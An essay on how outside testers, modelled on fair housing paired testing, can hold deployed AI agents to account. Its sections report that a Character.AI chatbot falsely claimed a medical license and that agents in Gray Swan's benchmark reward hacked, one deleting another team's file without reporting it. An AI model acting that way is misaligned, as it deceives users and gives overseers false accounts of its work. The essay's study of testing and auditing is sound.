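# Testing deployed AI agents from outside: what civil rights testers can teach

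## Civil rights testers, AI agents and outside audits

Civil rights testing checks whether a business treats people differently because of race, sex, disability or another legally protected trait. A tester poses as an ordinary customer or applicant and records how the business responds. Fair housing groups in the United States have sent testers to landlords and real estate agents for about seventy years, and American courts accept testers' findings as evidence. AI agents now do much of the work of answering renters. An AI agent is a system built on an AI model that pursues a task over several steps, using tools or acting on someone's behalf. Whether outsiders may test these agents as they test landlords is a newer question, and most of the relevant law is American.

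### An ordinary rental test

Suppose a landlord advertises a two-bedroom apartment, and a fair housing group wants to know whether the leasing office treats Black and white renters alike. The usual instrument is a paired test, in which two testers who are alike except for one trait make the same request. The procedure below follows Oh and Yinger (2015), in *What Have We Learned From Paired Testing in Housing Markets?*

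The group's test coordinator picks two people who can pass as typical renters and trains them together. Each gets a profile for the day, with an income, a job and a household. The profiles are nearly identical, and both qualify for the apartment. In the national studies, the minority tester is always assigned a slightly higher income, so a landlord can't easily cite income as the reason for a refusal.

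The testers then contact the leasing office separately, within a short period, though not so short that the agent grows suspicious. The order is usually random. Each asks about the advertised apartment, then about anything similar, and volunteers no other preferences. Afterward, without speaking to the other, each fills in a report form on how many apartments the agent mentioned, how many they were shown, and what rent they were quoted. A manager goes through each form with its tester to catch mistakes. The coordinator then compares the two accounts.

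A difference in how two testers are treated in a single comparison is not enough to prove discrimination. Turner and James (2015) point out in *Discrimination as an Object of Measurement* that another customer may have rented the apartment between the two visits.

The test has to be secret. *Changing Contexts and New Directions for the Use of Testing* (Freiberg and Squires, 2015) includes secrecy in its definition of testing and describes testers as stand-ins for ordinary consumers, generally with no special knowledge of the housing market. If the tested person or system notices the test and behaves differently (test recognition), the result no longer shows how ordinary renters are treated. Most tests also stop before a formal application, partly for legal reasons. The US Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD), which has paid for the largest studies of this kind, says in *Paired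 Testing and the Housing Discrimination Studies* (2014) that testers may not put false information into a rental or loan application.

### From landlord visits to national studies

In the 1940s, activists visited American landlords to see whether they treated people of color equally, according to *AI Auditing*, a set of university lecture slides by Head and Metaxa from 2026. The groups behind such work mostly had no enforcement powers, and often no law to enforce. *Making It Count* (Cherry and Bendick, 2018) describes how they used information to persuade people instead. Residents surveyed race relations in their own towns, using tests as one of several techniques, and in 1951 two of the method's promoters, Margot Haas Wormser and Claire Selltiz, published a manual for such surveys.

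The earliest housing tests that Oh and Yinger found in published records took place in November 1953 and March 1954. The Committee on Civil Rights in East Manhattan sent a Black tester and then a white one to 27 real estate firms and found discrimination at 22.

New York City's ban on discrimination in private housing took effect in 1958, giving testers a law to enforce. In August 1960 the New York branch of the Congress of Racial Equality, a civil rights group, took up the case of a Black family who had been told that a Brooklyn apartment was no longer available. Over the next five days, white testers who telephoned were told it was still available, while testers who said they were Black were told it had been rented. Activists in Chicago sent testers without waiting for a complaint, and by July 1966 they had documented 121 cases.

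The federal Fair Housing Act followed in 1968 and gave private fair housing groups standing to sue. To have standing in a US federal court, a plaintiff must show a concrete injury that the defendant caused and the court can remedy. In 1982 the Supreme Court upheld testing as a way to enforce the Act.

The federal government adopted testing more slowly, starting with research. In 1977 HUD ran its first national study, with 3,264 paired tests in 40 metropolitan areas. Three more followed, in 1989, 2000 and 2012, and all of them found discrimination. In 1978, though, HUD still hesitated to use testers to catch individual landlords. A federal report from that year, which Oh and Yinger quote, described HUD officials as reluctant to use testing because some people viewed it as harassment.

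Research tests and enforcement tests have different purposes, so they are designed differently. Researchers test a sample of businesses to estimate how common a practice is, so they draw the sample at random and hold every tester to the same script. They use disguise because people asked about discrimination tend to give the socially acceptable reply, as *An Introduction to Audit Studies in the Social Sciences* (Gaddis, 2017) notes. An enforcement test is aimed at one business, to gather evidence for a complaint or lawsuit, and the coordinator can change the plan as the facts come in. Turner and James add that HUD's recent research contracts forbid using findings about a particular landlord as evidence in court, although the findings may guide later enforcement tests.

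Several recent New York cases show why it helps to let testers change their plan. Freiberg and Squires report that agents told both the Black and the white tester that someone had already applied for the only apartment. When the testers returned with their supposed spouses, agents told the white couples that the application was no longer pending and that several apartments were available, but gave the Black couples the same answer as before. Researchers following a script that ended with the first visit would have rated those landlords as fair.

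Email allowed a cheaper kind of test, which researchers call a correspondence audit. They write several versions of an inquiry and randomly assign a version and a name to each landlord. Live testers cannot do this, because nobody can randomly assign a person's race. However, a correspondence audit answers a narrower question, since it shows only how a landlord responds to a first message.

From about 2010, researchers used the same technique to test software. In a 2013 study that Head and Metaxa include, the computer scientist Latanya Sweeney found that Google ads were 25 percent more likely to suggest an arrest record beside Black-sounding names than beside white-sounding ones. *Algorithmic Auditing and Social Justice*, a later paper by Briana Vecchione, Solon Barocas and Karen Levy, draws lessons for auditing algorithms from the history of housing and job audits (summarized in Balakrishnan,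 2022). An AI leasing agent is an obvious next subject because answering first messages is a large part of what it does.

### AI agents that answer renters

The best-known supplier of leasing agents in the United States is EliseAI, a New York company founded in 2017. Its software answers inquiries, guides tours, takes maintenance requests, follows up on late rent and handles lease renewals. In 2024 the owners of nearly 2.5 million American apartments were using its assistants, according to a New York Times story archived by the AI Incident Database. The company now says its clients oversee one in six US rental units, Smart Cities Dive reports, but the software may answer renters in only some of those homes.

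In September 2026 EliseAI launched an agent for property operations generally, from leasing inquiries to completing work orders (Russo 2026, *Proptech Unicorn EliseAI Launches AI Agent Apollo*). Later that month investors valued the company at $4 billion (Russo 2026, *EliseAI, Manhattan-Based Proptech Unicorn, Raises $350M*). In a survey of 50 Canadian apartment operators that EliseAI itself released, fewer than half had integrated AI into their operations (RENX, *Less than half of multifamily operators have integrated AI into operations*).

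Renters do not always know when they are dealing with an AI. A reporter for the news site SFGate went to an apartment building's leasing office and asked for "Grace P," the leasing agent who had been sending emails. The woman at the desk said Grace P was the building's AI assistant. Slashdot's *AI Now Helps Manage 16% of America's Apartments*, which excerpts the story, also mentions a 280-unit complex with no human leasing office on site.

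Suppose a landlord's AI agent offers a Friday tour to a renter with a typically white name and a place on the waiting list to one with a typically Black name. The fault may lie in the model, the general-purpose system that produces the text. It may have picked up an association between names and reliability from its training data. The fault may instead lie in the agent, meaning the model together with the software around it. For example, a scheduling tool may rank inquiries and reserve the good slots for those ranked highest. Or the landlord may have instructed the agent to favor people who seem "a good fit for the building" and left the software to determine who fits.

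Each fault needs a different repair, and different companies may have to make it. The developer builds the model or the agent (these may be two different developers), and the deployer puts it to work with the public. For example, an email notice from the property manager Bozzuto warns renters that replies "may be human and/or AI generated" and that a third party collects the emails. That third party is EliseAI, according to Forney's Findings' *Despite unclear accountability rules, housing providers implement AI leasing agents*, so Bozzuto is the deployer and EliseAI the developer. The agent's conversations are not all handled by AI alone. By EliseAI's own count, 86.7 percent run without human intervention, and a person steps in on the rest.

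A fair housing group has reason to test housing chatbots even if nobody intends to discriminate. The US Government Accountability Office, a watchdog that works for Congress, warned in *AI Is Changing Home Buying and Renting* (2025) that chatbots might steer people toward only some listings or neighborhoods, which fair housing law may forbid. EliseAI's chief experience officer told Smart Cities Dive that the company leaves its AI no room for interpretation on fair housing matters. That may well be true, but a renter can't check it, because she sees only her own conversation and has nothing to compare it with. Consumer Reports made the same point about hiring in a 2022 paper on auditing algorithms, noting that a woman rejected by a résumé filter may never learn that it let through a man with similar experience.

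### Outside testers and everyone else who tests

An outside tester is not employed or hired by the developer or deployer and does not depend on their permission. Many other kinds of people also look for faults in AI systems.

An invited auditor works for the company it audits. Consumer Reports distrusts this arrangement because a company that pays for its own audit can choose which product the auditor sees, how much information to share and what standard to apply. A red team attacks a company's system at the company's request, so that the company can fix weaknesses before anyone else finds them. A bug bounty hunter is usually a stranger to the company, but has accepted a public offer of payment for reporting flaws within set rules. Mystery shoppers come closest to civil rights testers in technique, since they also pose as customers, but the business usually hires them to check on its own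 staff.

A laboratory benchmark, a fixed set of questions or tasks that researchers give a model, usually away from any customer, has less in common with civil rights testing. A good score is some evidence of what the model can do, but much weaker evidence of how it will behave after a landlord has connected it to a booking calendar and written it a page of instructions.

Most of these cases can be sorted by what the tester sends and whether the tester has permission. Some testers send matched inputs, which are ordinary requests that differ in one trait, as in the rental test above. Others use adversarial probing, which means choosing inputs to make the system fail, for example by repeatedly pressing a leasing agent to say which tenants the landlord would rather not have.

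| | With permission | Without permission |
|---|---|---|
| **Matched inputs** | An invited auditor who runs paired tests | A civil rights tester, at a leasing office or writing to an AI agent |
| **Adversarial inputs** | A red team; a bug bounty hunter | An outsider who tries to talk the agent into breaking its rules |

There is no sharp line between ordinary requests and attempts to produce a violation, or between testing with and without permission. A coordinator who sends testers back a third and a fourth time because the first visits turned up nothing is still making ordinary requests, but has begun to choose them for their chance of producing a violation. A company may give limited permission through a safe harbor, a promise not to punish good-faith testers who keep to stated conditions. A law can provide the same protection without the company's consent.

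The disputes are in the right-hand column. A fair housing group might send a landlord's AI agent two thousand inquiries in matched pairs, find that it offers fewer tours to renters with Black-sounding names, and take the result to the landlord and then to a regulator. Most people would call that accountability. If the pairs showed no difference, the group could instead coax the agent for an hour until it produced a discriminatory sentence, then sue over the sentence. The landlord will call this entrapment, which means inducing someone to commit a wrong they would not otherwise have committed, in order to hold them responsible for it. Or the group could run the first test fairly, then offer to keep quiet for a fee or sell the transcripts to a rival software company. Even if the messages were identical to those in the first example, this would be extraction, which means using a test mainly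 to take something of value, whether settlement money, data or a model's abilities.

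## When a test holds someone to account

A fair housing group that finds a biased leasing agent can publish its findings, but the landlord can ignore them, so publishing alone doesn't hold the landlord to account. In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), the public administration scholar Mark Bovens defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum, such as a court, regulator or licensing board. The actor has to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgment, and the actor may face consequences.

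For a test of an AI agent, this means that an identifiable party must answer to a forum, by a known standard, and could face consequences. Bovens's wording doesn't mention a standard, but a forum can't judge without one, and holding a landlord to a rule the tester made up afterward would be unfair. A landlord who convinces a regulator that two renters got different replies for an innocent reason has still given an account, even if no consequences follow.

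Exposure means publishing a finding that nobody is required to act on. It can be powerful, and the activists who surveyed American towns in the 1940s and 1950s often had nothing else to rely on. It differs from accountability, even though a bad headline may cost a company more than a lawsuit would, because the company doesn't have to explain anything and nobody has checked whether the tester got it right. If customers never hear of the finding, or have nowhere else to go, the company loses nothing. Renters are often in that position, since few people choose an apartment by its leasing software.

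### Open Communities v. Harbor Group

Elizabeth Richardson wanted to rent an apartment in Wheeling, a suburb northwest of Chicago. She had a Housing Choice Voucher, a federal subsidy (often called Section 8) that covers part of a low-income tenant's rent. When she used the automated leasing assistant on the property manager's website, it replied that the company would not accept her voucher. She complained to Open Communities, a nonprofit fair housing group in the northern suburbs. The group then spent months looking into similar replies at more than 100 of the manager's properties, according to its own account (Open Communities, 2024).

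The manager was Harbor Group, a Virginia company that said it had about 55,000 apartments, Evanston Now reported. In *Fair Housing Lawsuit Challenges Discriminatory AI Tools Used by Local Housing Provider* (2023), Open Communities described a consistent pattern of blanket refusals across several states.

A paired test would have added little here, because Richardson had the refusal in writing. But she couldn't know whether it was a mistake at one building or a company policy, and finding out meant looking at many buildings.

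On September 25, 2023, Richardson and Open Communities sued in federal court in Chicago. They alleged, in a passage of the complaint quoted in The Daily Northwestern, that the defendants had "intentionally employed" the software to communicate a blanket policy against vouchers. They asked for damages and a court order to end the practice.

The Fair Housing Act bars discrimination by race, religion, sex, disability and several other traits, but not by the source of a tenant's rent money. The plaintiffs therefore relied on disparate impact, the theory that a neutral policy can still break the law if it falls much more heavily on a protected group and the landlord has no adequate justification. Richardson is Black. According to Open Communities, Black people make up 78 percent of voucher holders in Illinois and 85 percent in the Chicago area, so most of the voucher holders excluded by a rule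 against vouchers there are Black.

Harbor could have known of this standard before anyone tested its software. The US Supreme Court accepted disparate-impact claims under the Act in 2015, in *Texas Department of Housing and Community Affairs v. Inclusive Communities Project*, and HUD warned in 2021 that policies against vouchers could have a discriminatory effect. The plaintiffs might still have lost, because the 2015 decision requires them to show that the policy itself caused the disparity and allows a defendant to offer a legitimate reason for the policy. In April 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to give disparate-impact enforcement low priority, which leaves more of the enforcement to private groups.

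The plaintiffs also sued PERQ, the Indianapolis company that supplied the assistant. Although Harbor decided which tenants to accept, Open Communities accused the two companies of acting together to use software that detected voucher holders and sent them a refusal. Suing both also had a practical advantage, because a renter can't see whether the landlord or the developer wrote a particular reply, and if she sues only one, it can blame the other.

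Court records on Law360 show that Judge Sara L. Ellis signed a consent decree on January 23, 2024, four months after the suit began. A consent decree is a settlement that a judge turns into a court order, so a party who breaks it has to answer to the court. Harbor promised not to turn voucher holders away solely because of their source of income. For two years, it would report to Open Communities its voucher applications and denials in Illinois and seven other states. Open Communities would train Harbor's employees, review Harbor's policies with the company, and help both companies write suitable replies about vouchers.

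According to Evanston Now, PERQ agreed not to supply any client, not only Harbor, with a leasing assistant that violates the Act by automatically refusing voucher holders. Richardson's complaint would therefore change the software that landlords in other states get. If the plaintiffs had sued only Harbor, PERQ could have kept selling an assistant that gave the same replies to its other clients.

The reporting requirement was also well chosen. Harbor could have changed the assistant's replies while its employees kept rejecting the same applicants by phone, and a test of the software alone would have missed those rejections. Figures on applications and denials can reveal them, though Open Communities had to rely on Harbor to report the figures honestly.

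Neither company admitted wrongdoing. According to the decree, they settled "solely to avoid the cost of additional litigation," and the parties kept the financial terms confidential. No court decided whether the software had discriminated, so the case is evidence that a test can lead to enforceable duties, but only weak evidence of what the companies did. It is a slightly incomplete example of accountability under Bovens's definition, because the forum could have passed judgment but never had to. The public also never heard how Harbor would have explained the replies.

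Another reason for caution in applying the case to current AI agents is that PERQ's product, which Open Communities described as "preprogrammed conversational" AI, was much simpler. With preprogrammed software, a refusal repeated at a hundred buildings probably means that someone wrote or approved it. An agent built on a language model may answer the same question differently from one day to the next, and may refuse a voucher although nobody instructed it to. A landlord could then truthfully say that it had no policy against vouchers.

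That answer would help the landlord against a charge of intentional discrimination. It would help less in a disparate-impact case, where plaintiffs don't have to prove intent. But they would still have to identify a practice that caused the disparity, and using an agent to answer renters is a vaguer practice than a written ban.

### Pennsylvania's suit against Character.AI

Pennsylvania's case against Character.AI began with one investigator using a free account. The service lets people chat with fictional characters, many of them created by other users. It had more than 20 million monthly users and 18 million characters, according to the Pennsylvania Department of State's *Petition for Review in the Nature of a Complaint in Equity* (2026), the court filing that started the lawsuit.

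The investigator worked for the state department that licenses professionals. He signed up from Harrisburg with his government email address, searched for "psychiatry" and found many characters. He chose one named Emilie, described as "Doctor of psychiatry. You are her patient." By April 17, 2026, users had interacted with the character about 45,500 times.

He wrote that he had been feeling sad, empty, unmotivated and tired all the time. The chatbot mentioned depression and offered to book an assessment. He asked whether Emilie could do the assessment herself, to see if medication might help. "Well technically, I could," the chatbot replied. "It's within my remit as a Doctor." In further replies, it claimed a degree from Imperial College London, seven years of practice and a British medical registration. When he asked about a license in Pennsylvania, the chatbot claimed to have one, mentioned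 a stint in Philadelphia and gave a Pennsylvania license number that was not valid.

A company might object that an investigator who asks such questions is provoking the failure, but a careful patient would ask them too.

On May 1 the state asked Commonwealth Court to order Character Technologies, the company behind the service, to stop. Fortune (2026) reported that Governor Josh Shapiro's administration called the suit a "first of its kind enforcement action" by a governor. Kentucky had already sued the company in January.

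As Duane Morris' *No AI Law, No Problem* points out, the state relied on its decades-old Medical Practice Act, so it did not need a law about AI. Under the Act, only a medical doctor may practice medicine, purport to practice it, or use a title such as "physician" to appear authorized to practice it. This kind of rule is convenient for a tester. The law bans the claim itself, whoever hears it, so a paired test would be pointless. The state also does not have to estimate how often the chatbots make such claims, since a single one can break the law. The Commonwealth of Pennsylvania said when it announced the suit that several characters had claimed to be licensed professionals, but the court filing describes only the conversation with Emilie.

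It is less clear that Character Technologies is the right party to hold responsible. A spokesperson told NPR that users created the characters, that the characters are fictional and meant for entertainment, and that every chat carries prominent disclaimers (Michigan Public, *Pennsylvania sues Character.AI over claims chatbot posed as doctor*, 2026). This defense has some merit. Novelists don't need a medical license to write about doctors, and most people who go to a website to talk with invented characters know the characters are invented.

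The defense is weaker for the license number. A user presumably wrote the description of Emilie as a psychiatrist, but nothing in the state's account suggests that the user also wrote the claim about Pennsylvania. That claim most likely came from the company's own model, in answer to a question the character's creator could not have foreseen. A specific, official-looking number in the middle of a conversation about depression can also undercut a general notice that everything is fiction. The court will have to decide whether the company, by running the chatbot, held itself out as a doctor. When Duane Morris wrote about the case in May, no court had ruled on the allegations.

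A private tester could have had the same conversation with Emilie for free, but could not have taken it to court in the same way. The Medical Practice Act lets the licensing board or a state commissioner ask for an order against unlicensed practice, and the Pennsylvania Department of State notes in its first footnote that they need not show that anyone was individually injured. Private plaintiffs generally have to show an injury, and a healthy tester who never believed Emilie was a doctor would struggle to do so. (The families who settled with Character.AI in January 2026 had alleged real harm, including suicides.) A government also has an advantage if the company it sues goes bankrupt. A US bankruptcy filing normally freezes lawsuits against the company, including private suits for damages, but the law exempts suits by governments enforcing their regulatory powers.

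A private tester can still send the transcript to the licensing board. This takes almost no money or effort and puts the finding before people who can act on it. But the board chooses its cases, and the tester can't compel it to act. It may have too few investigators or prefer a famous defendant to an obscure one. Fair housing groups are in a stronger position because Congress allowed private parties to enforce the Fair Housing Act, although an organization's right to sue is limited.

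### Gray Swan's Frontier Hazard Tracker

On December 1, 2026, the AI security company Gray Swan began publishing test results that no court or regulator had asked for. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* covers 17 benchmarks and has reports on 78 models. One benchmark measures how often AI agents exploit loopholes to get credit for ordinary tasks without properly doing them, which researchers call reward hacking.

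*OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the test has 25 scenarios in 11 software environments and that Gray Swan runs each variant five times. In one scenario, an agent has to free up space in storage that several teams share. One agent deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished without reporting it.

OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8 percent of runs, the lowest rate of the 20 models tested. Two Anthropic models, Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5, cheated in 4.1 percent, and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated in 62.8 percent. The margins of error are wide because there were so few scenarios. For Opus 5.5, the plausible range is 1.2 to 7.8 percent. A second round of tests could easily reorder the models near the top, but it would be very unlikely to bring Gemini 3.8 Flash close to them.

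A company choosing a model for its leasing agent could use these figures, and the tracker is partly meant for that. Zico Kolter, a co-founder of Gray Swan, hopes it will start a "race to the top" in which developers compete on safety, according to InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a Ukrainian version of a TechCrunch story. Developers care about rankings, so the race may happen.

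Still, the test exposes developers without holding them to account. Google doesn't have to explain the 62.8 percent to anyone. Gray Swan has a page for reporting errors, and TechCrunch asked several developers for comment, but no rule requires developers to respond. Gray Swan also decided for itself what counts as cheating. Deleting another team's file is plainly bad behavior, but the developer may never have promised that its model wouldn't do it.

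US consumer protection law forbids deceptive advertising. If a developer advertised an agent that never takes forbidden shortcuts, a high cheating rate could support a complaint to the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces that law. The complaint would need evidence about the product customers buy, because an agent with different tools and instructions may not behave as it did in Gray Swan's scenarios.

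Gray Swan also has a commercial interest in the subject. It sells one product that protects AI systems while they run and another that attacks them to find weaknesses. The more buyers worry about misbehaving AI, the more reason they have to buy these products. Gray Swan called itself "trusted by every major frontier lab" in the title of its announcement of a $40 million funding round. Madrona's *Defining The Frontier of AI Security*, written by one of its investors, lists Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta, Amazon and Google DeepMind among the companies that use Gray Swan's technology. In 2024, Kolter also joined the board of OpenAI, whose model came first, and PulseAugur's *Gray Swan tackles AI security risks with advanced red teaming tools* describes him as a member.

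This doesn't show that anyone skewed the results. Google DeepMind is apparently a customer too, and one of its models came last. Gray Swan says it pays for the public tests itself and keeps editorial control, and Faisal mentions a written conflict-of-interest policy. But Faisal also notes that the company sells private evaluations to developers. A company with these customers is only partly an outside tester.

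Readers can't easily check the work either. Gray Swan publishes its data but sensibly keeps the test questions private, so that developers don't end up training new models on them. In a lawsuit, Google could demand to see the evidence against it and bring its own expert, but with the tracker it depends on Gray Swan being willing to listen.

### From a finding to an answer

Suppose the fair housing group is testing a landlord's AI leasing agent and wants more than publicity. It should decide which rule it is testing before it sends the first inquiry, because the rule determines how much evidence it needs. One transcript may be enough to show that a chatbot claimed a medical license. The group would want replies from many buildings to show a blanket refusal of vouchers. If it suspects that the agent offers fewer tours to Black renters, it needs to compare its replies to them with its replies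 to other renters, since an invitation to join a waiting list is legal by itself.

The group also has to find someone who can take responsibility for the agent and fix it. It will often have to approach both the landlord and the developer, since a landlord can do little about a fault in the model except complain to the supplier or stop using the product. Their contracts may specify who is responsible, but renters and testers don't get to read them.

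The group should show its evidence to whoever has to answer for the results and give them time to respond, preferably before it publishes anything. The landlord may know, for example, that the last Friday tour was taken by the time the second inquiry arrived. But early notice could let a developer quietly correct the agent's replies to those particular questions and then deny there was ever a problem. The group can guard against this by saving dated copies of every exchange and holding back some of its inquiries for later. If the group goes straight to court, legal procedure sets the timetable. Pennsylvania's filing, for example, gave Character Technologies thirty days to respond.

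A remedy has to address the whole fault, not only the case a tester found. Deleting Emilie would have been easy, but the investigator's search had found many other characters in the same field. In the leasing agent's case, an apology to one tester would not help real renters who kept getting the same treatment. A better remedy would change the agent's instructions or software and have the landlord contact renters whom the agent had wrongly put on the waiting list, because they, unlike the testers, had lost a chance at an apartment they wanted.

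Finally, someone has to test the agent again. Harbor's two years of reports suited software whose replies changed only when somebody rewrote them. A leasing agent can change overnight when its developer switches models, and a fault that disappeared in March may return in June. Gray Swan's practice of testing each new release fits better. The fair housing group could ask for similar testing in a settlement that also requires the developer to announce major updates. The group should use new names and wording each time, or it will learn only whether the developer fixed the agent's answers to the old questions.

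## What a matched pair of testers can prove

A fair housing group that suspects a landlord of offering fewer tours to Black renters can't prove it by comparing how he treated his real customers. Turner, Santos and colleagues (2013) point out in *Housing Discrimination Against Racial and Ethnic Minorities 2012*, the report on HUD's latest national study, that white and minority households in the United States also differ in employment, income, assets and debts. The landlord could therefore answer that he had looked only at income.

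Matching rules out this answer, because both testers claim incomes that clearly qualify them for the apartment. In HUD's studies, they are also the same age and gender and claim similar education. Ideally, race is the only difference the landlord can notice. According to Oh and Yinger, if he still treats them differently, the explanation could be discrimination or chance. Chance should favor the Black tester about as often as the white one, so if landlords favor white testers more often across many pairs, researchers attribute the imbalance to race.

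The weak point of a paired test is that the white tester might also be the more charming one. Oh and Yinger accept that paired tests can't fully rule this out, but consider bias unlikely in a well-managed study because renting is a fairly simple transaction and agents ask about few traits. For the 2000 national study, researchers also recorded some testers' actual incomes and education, and accounting for these hardly changed the results.

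### Guarding against other explanations

The order of the visits matters because whoever comes second is more likely to find the apartment gone. In the 1977 national study, Black testers always went first in rental tests and white testers always went first in sales tests. If someone else rented an apartment between the visits, the white tester would have missed it, which would have hidden some discrimination. A house sold between the visits would have made discrimination look worse than it was. The later national studies chose the order at random so that such accidents would affect both groups alike.

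Training makes the two testers behave alike, but it can also lead them to expect discrimination. To avoid this, some coordinators tell testers only that they are helping with a study of how agents market housing, and don't mention that they have a partner. In the 1989 and 2000 national studies, researchers explained the real purpose, partly because testers of different races trained together and would have guessed it. Minority testers also needed some warning about how they might be treated. In 1989, one real estate agent saw a Black tester getting out of a car and promptly drove away. Many testers that year came back upset and angry.

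A tester who expects discrimination may help produce it. In a series of job tests by the Urban Institute, a research organization, trainers told testers about "the pervasive problem of discrimination in the United States." The economists James Heckman and Peter Siegelman objected in 1993 that these testers might have subconsciously behaved in interviews in ways that led to the expected result. *Detecting Discrimination in Audit and Correspondence Studies* (Neumark, 2012) recounts the criticism.

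This danger is one reason to keep the testers apart until both have filled in their forms. A tester who doesn't know that her partner saw three apartments can't change her own account to exaggerate the difference. Research forms offer fixed answers so that researchers can compare thousands of tests, while enforcement forms leave room for a detailed narrative because a court will want to know exactly what the agent said.

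### A hundred pairs

Suppose the group runs 100 paired tests and records which testers get a tour.

| | Black tester gets a tour | Black tester gets no tour |
|---|---|---|
| **White tester gets a tour** | 70 | 18 |
| **White tester gets no tour** | 8 | 4 |

The gross measure is the share of tests that favor one group, and 18 percent favored the white tester. The net measure subtracts the share that favored the Black tester, 8 percent, which leaves 10 percentage points. The net measure also equals the gap between the two success rates, since 88 white testers and 78 Black testers got a tour.

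The gross measure usually overestimates discrimination, because some of the 18 Black testers probably lost out by accident. The net measure corrects for this by using the tests that favor minority testers to estimate how often chance alone produces a difference, as *Housing Discrimination Among Available Housing Units in 2012* explains. If all 8 results in favor of Black testers were accidents, then about 8 of the 18 in favor of white testers probably were too, which leaves 10.

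The net measure is too low if some of those 8 results were not accidents. Rental agents may prefer Black renters in mostly Black neighborhoods, or steer white renters away from particular apartments. The subtraction then cancels discrimination against Black renters with discrimination in their favor, so the net measure misses some of both. Turner and colleagues therefore treat it as a lower bound on systematic discrimination.

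In a sample this small, however, even the 10 points could be luck. McNemar's test, a standard check for paired data, ignores the 74 pairs in which both testers got the same result. If race made no difference, each of the other 26 should be like the toss of a fair coin. The test compares the actual split with an even one:

(18 − 8)² ÷ (18 + 8) = 100 ÷ 26 ≈ 3.85

McNemar's formula gives a p-value just under 0.05. The p-value is the probability of a split at least as uneven as 18 to 8 if race made no difference. But the formula is an approximation that works best when many pairs differ. The exact binomial test, which counts all the ways 26 coin tosses can split at least that unevenly, gives a p-value of about 0.08.

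The same 100 tests give a p-value of 0.049 on one calculation and 0.08 on the other, so only the first is statistically significant at the usual cutoff of 0.05. The group should report the exact result, since the landlord's expert will. But a difference this small should not decide whether a landlord is judged to discriminate. The margin of error is more informative. The 95 percent range for the net measure runs from about 0 to about 20 points, so the results are compatible with a landlord who hardly discriminates and with one who denies tours to one in five Black renters because of their race. With 400 pairs in the same proportions, both p-values would be below 0.001.

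The group should also decide beforehand which outcome it will count. Testers record many things, including callbacks, rents, deposits and the number of apartments they saw. If the group checked eight unrelated outcomes for a fair landlord, it would have about a one in three chance of finding at least one "significant" difference.

The 4 pairs in which neither tester got a tour provide no evidence about race, but two testers can be treated equally and still be treated badly. For example, a landlord who refuses every voucher holder, as Open Communities accused Harbor Group of doing, would score zero on the net measure if both testers had vouchers.

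### HUD's 2012 study

The Urban Institute ran HUD's latest national study, which included 8,047 paired tests in 28 metropolitan areas. Researchers chose homes and apartments at random from recent advertisements and sent a white tester and a Black, Hispanic or Asian tester to ask about each. The testers tried to make an appointment, then asked in person what was available, then asked to see it.

Housing agents rarely refused minority renters an appointment that they gave to white renters, and almost always told them about at least one apartment. But they mentioned 11.4 percent fewer apartments to Black renters than to equally qualified white renters, and showed Black renters 4.2 percent fewer. For Hispanic renters, the shortfalls were 12.5 and 7.5 percent, and for Asian renters 9.8 and 6.6 percent. Black and Asian home buyers faced larger gaps in the number of homes they were shown, at 17.7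 and 18.8 percent, while Hispanic buyers fared about as well as white ones.

Chance played a large part in individual tests. *Minority Renters Face Discrimination in Housing Search* (2013), published by the National Low Income Housing Coalition, an advocacy group, gives results for rental tests that paired a white tester with a Black tester. Agents told the white tester about more apartments in 27.5 percent of these tests and the Black tester about more in 18.5 percent. The gross measure is therefore 27.5 percent and the net measure 9 points. If all the results that favored Black testers were due to chance, then about two-thirds of those that favored white testers probably were too. A fair housing group that sued after every test that favored the white tester would often be suing over a chance difference.

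The researchers also checked whether agents could tell a tester's race. Three people judged each tester's race from a name and a voice recording, and three others did so with a photograph as well. Black and Asian testers whose race was easy to identify from name and speech were more likely to be denied an appointment than minority testers who seemed white. This is evidence that race explains the gap, because an unrelated difference between testers would have no obvious reason to matter more when race was easier to recognize.

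The study probably understates discrimination. All its testers were clearly well qualified, and Turner and colleagues cite research in which less qualified applicants faced more discrimination. The tests also ended before any application or lease negotiation. They covered only advertised housing, so they would miss landlords like one in the Bronx whom Freiberg and Squires describe. He had hundreds of apartments but never advertised, relying on referrals from his white tenants. His manager told a white tester, "If you run ads, you get all kinds of things."

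The four national studies suggest that the most blatant discrimination has declined since 1977. The table gives Oh and Yinger's figures for rental tests with Black and white testers. The gross measure is the percentage of tests that favored the white tester, and the net measure is in percentage points.

| Study | Advertised apartment available: gross | Net | Inspected more apartments: gross | Net |
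|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1977 | 30 | 19 | 27 | 6 |
| 1989 | 19 | 7 | 34 | 19 |
| 2000 | 12 | 4 | 23 | 7 |
| 2012 | 5 | 0 | 18 | 3 |

By 2012, agents had almost stopped telling only the white tester that the advertised apartment was available. But the net gap between white and Black testers in apartments inspected tripled from 1977 to 1989 before it fell. Turner and colleagues suggest that agents who no longer refused Black renters outright may have shown them fewer apartments instead. If so, anyone who recorded only outright refusals would have mistaken a change in how agents discriminated for a decline in discrimination.

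Home buyers saw less improvement. The net gap in homes inspected fell from 10 points in 1977 to 9 in 2012. Racial steering also became more common, although the differences between the neighborhoods were small. Agents recommended homes in whiter areas to the white tester more often than to the Black tester, by a net 4 points in 2000 and 8 points in 2012.

These trends are approximate because the method changed. In 1977 the testers asked about a type of home, while later testers asked about a particular advertised home. In 2012 some testers made their appointments by email.

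### Heckman and Siegelman's objection

Written applications avoid many of the problems of live testers, whose charm or expectation of discrimination can affect the results. But Heckman and Siegelman had another objection, which applies even to perfectly matched written applications.

An employer who reads a résumé has to guess at everything it leaves out. Suppose employers believe, correctly, that Black and white applicants are equally good on average in these hidden qualities, but that white applicants vary more. An employer who interviews anyone likely enough to clear a certain bar may then treat the two groups differently without holding race against anyone. In a simplified version of Neumark's model:

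probability of an interview = Φ((x + γ − c) ÷ σ)

Here x is the value of the résumé, c is the employer's threshold, σ is the spread of the hidden qualities, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Researchers want to measure γ, the penalty for being Black. It is negative if employers discriminate against Black applicants and zero if they don't.

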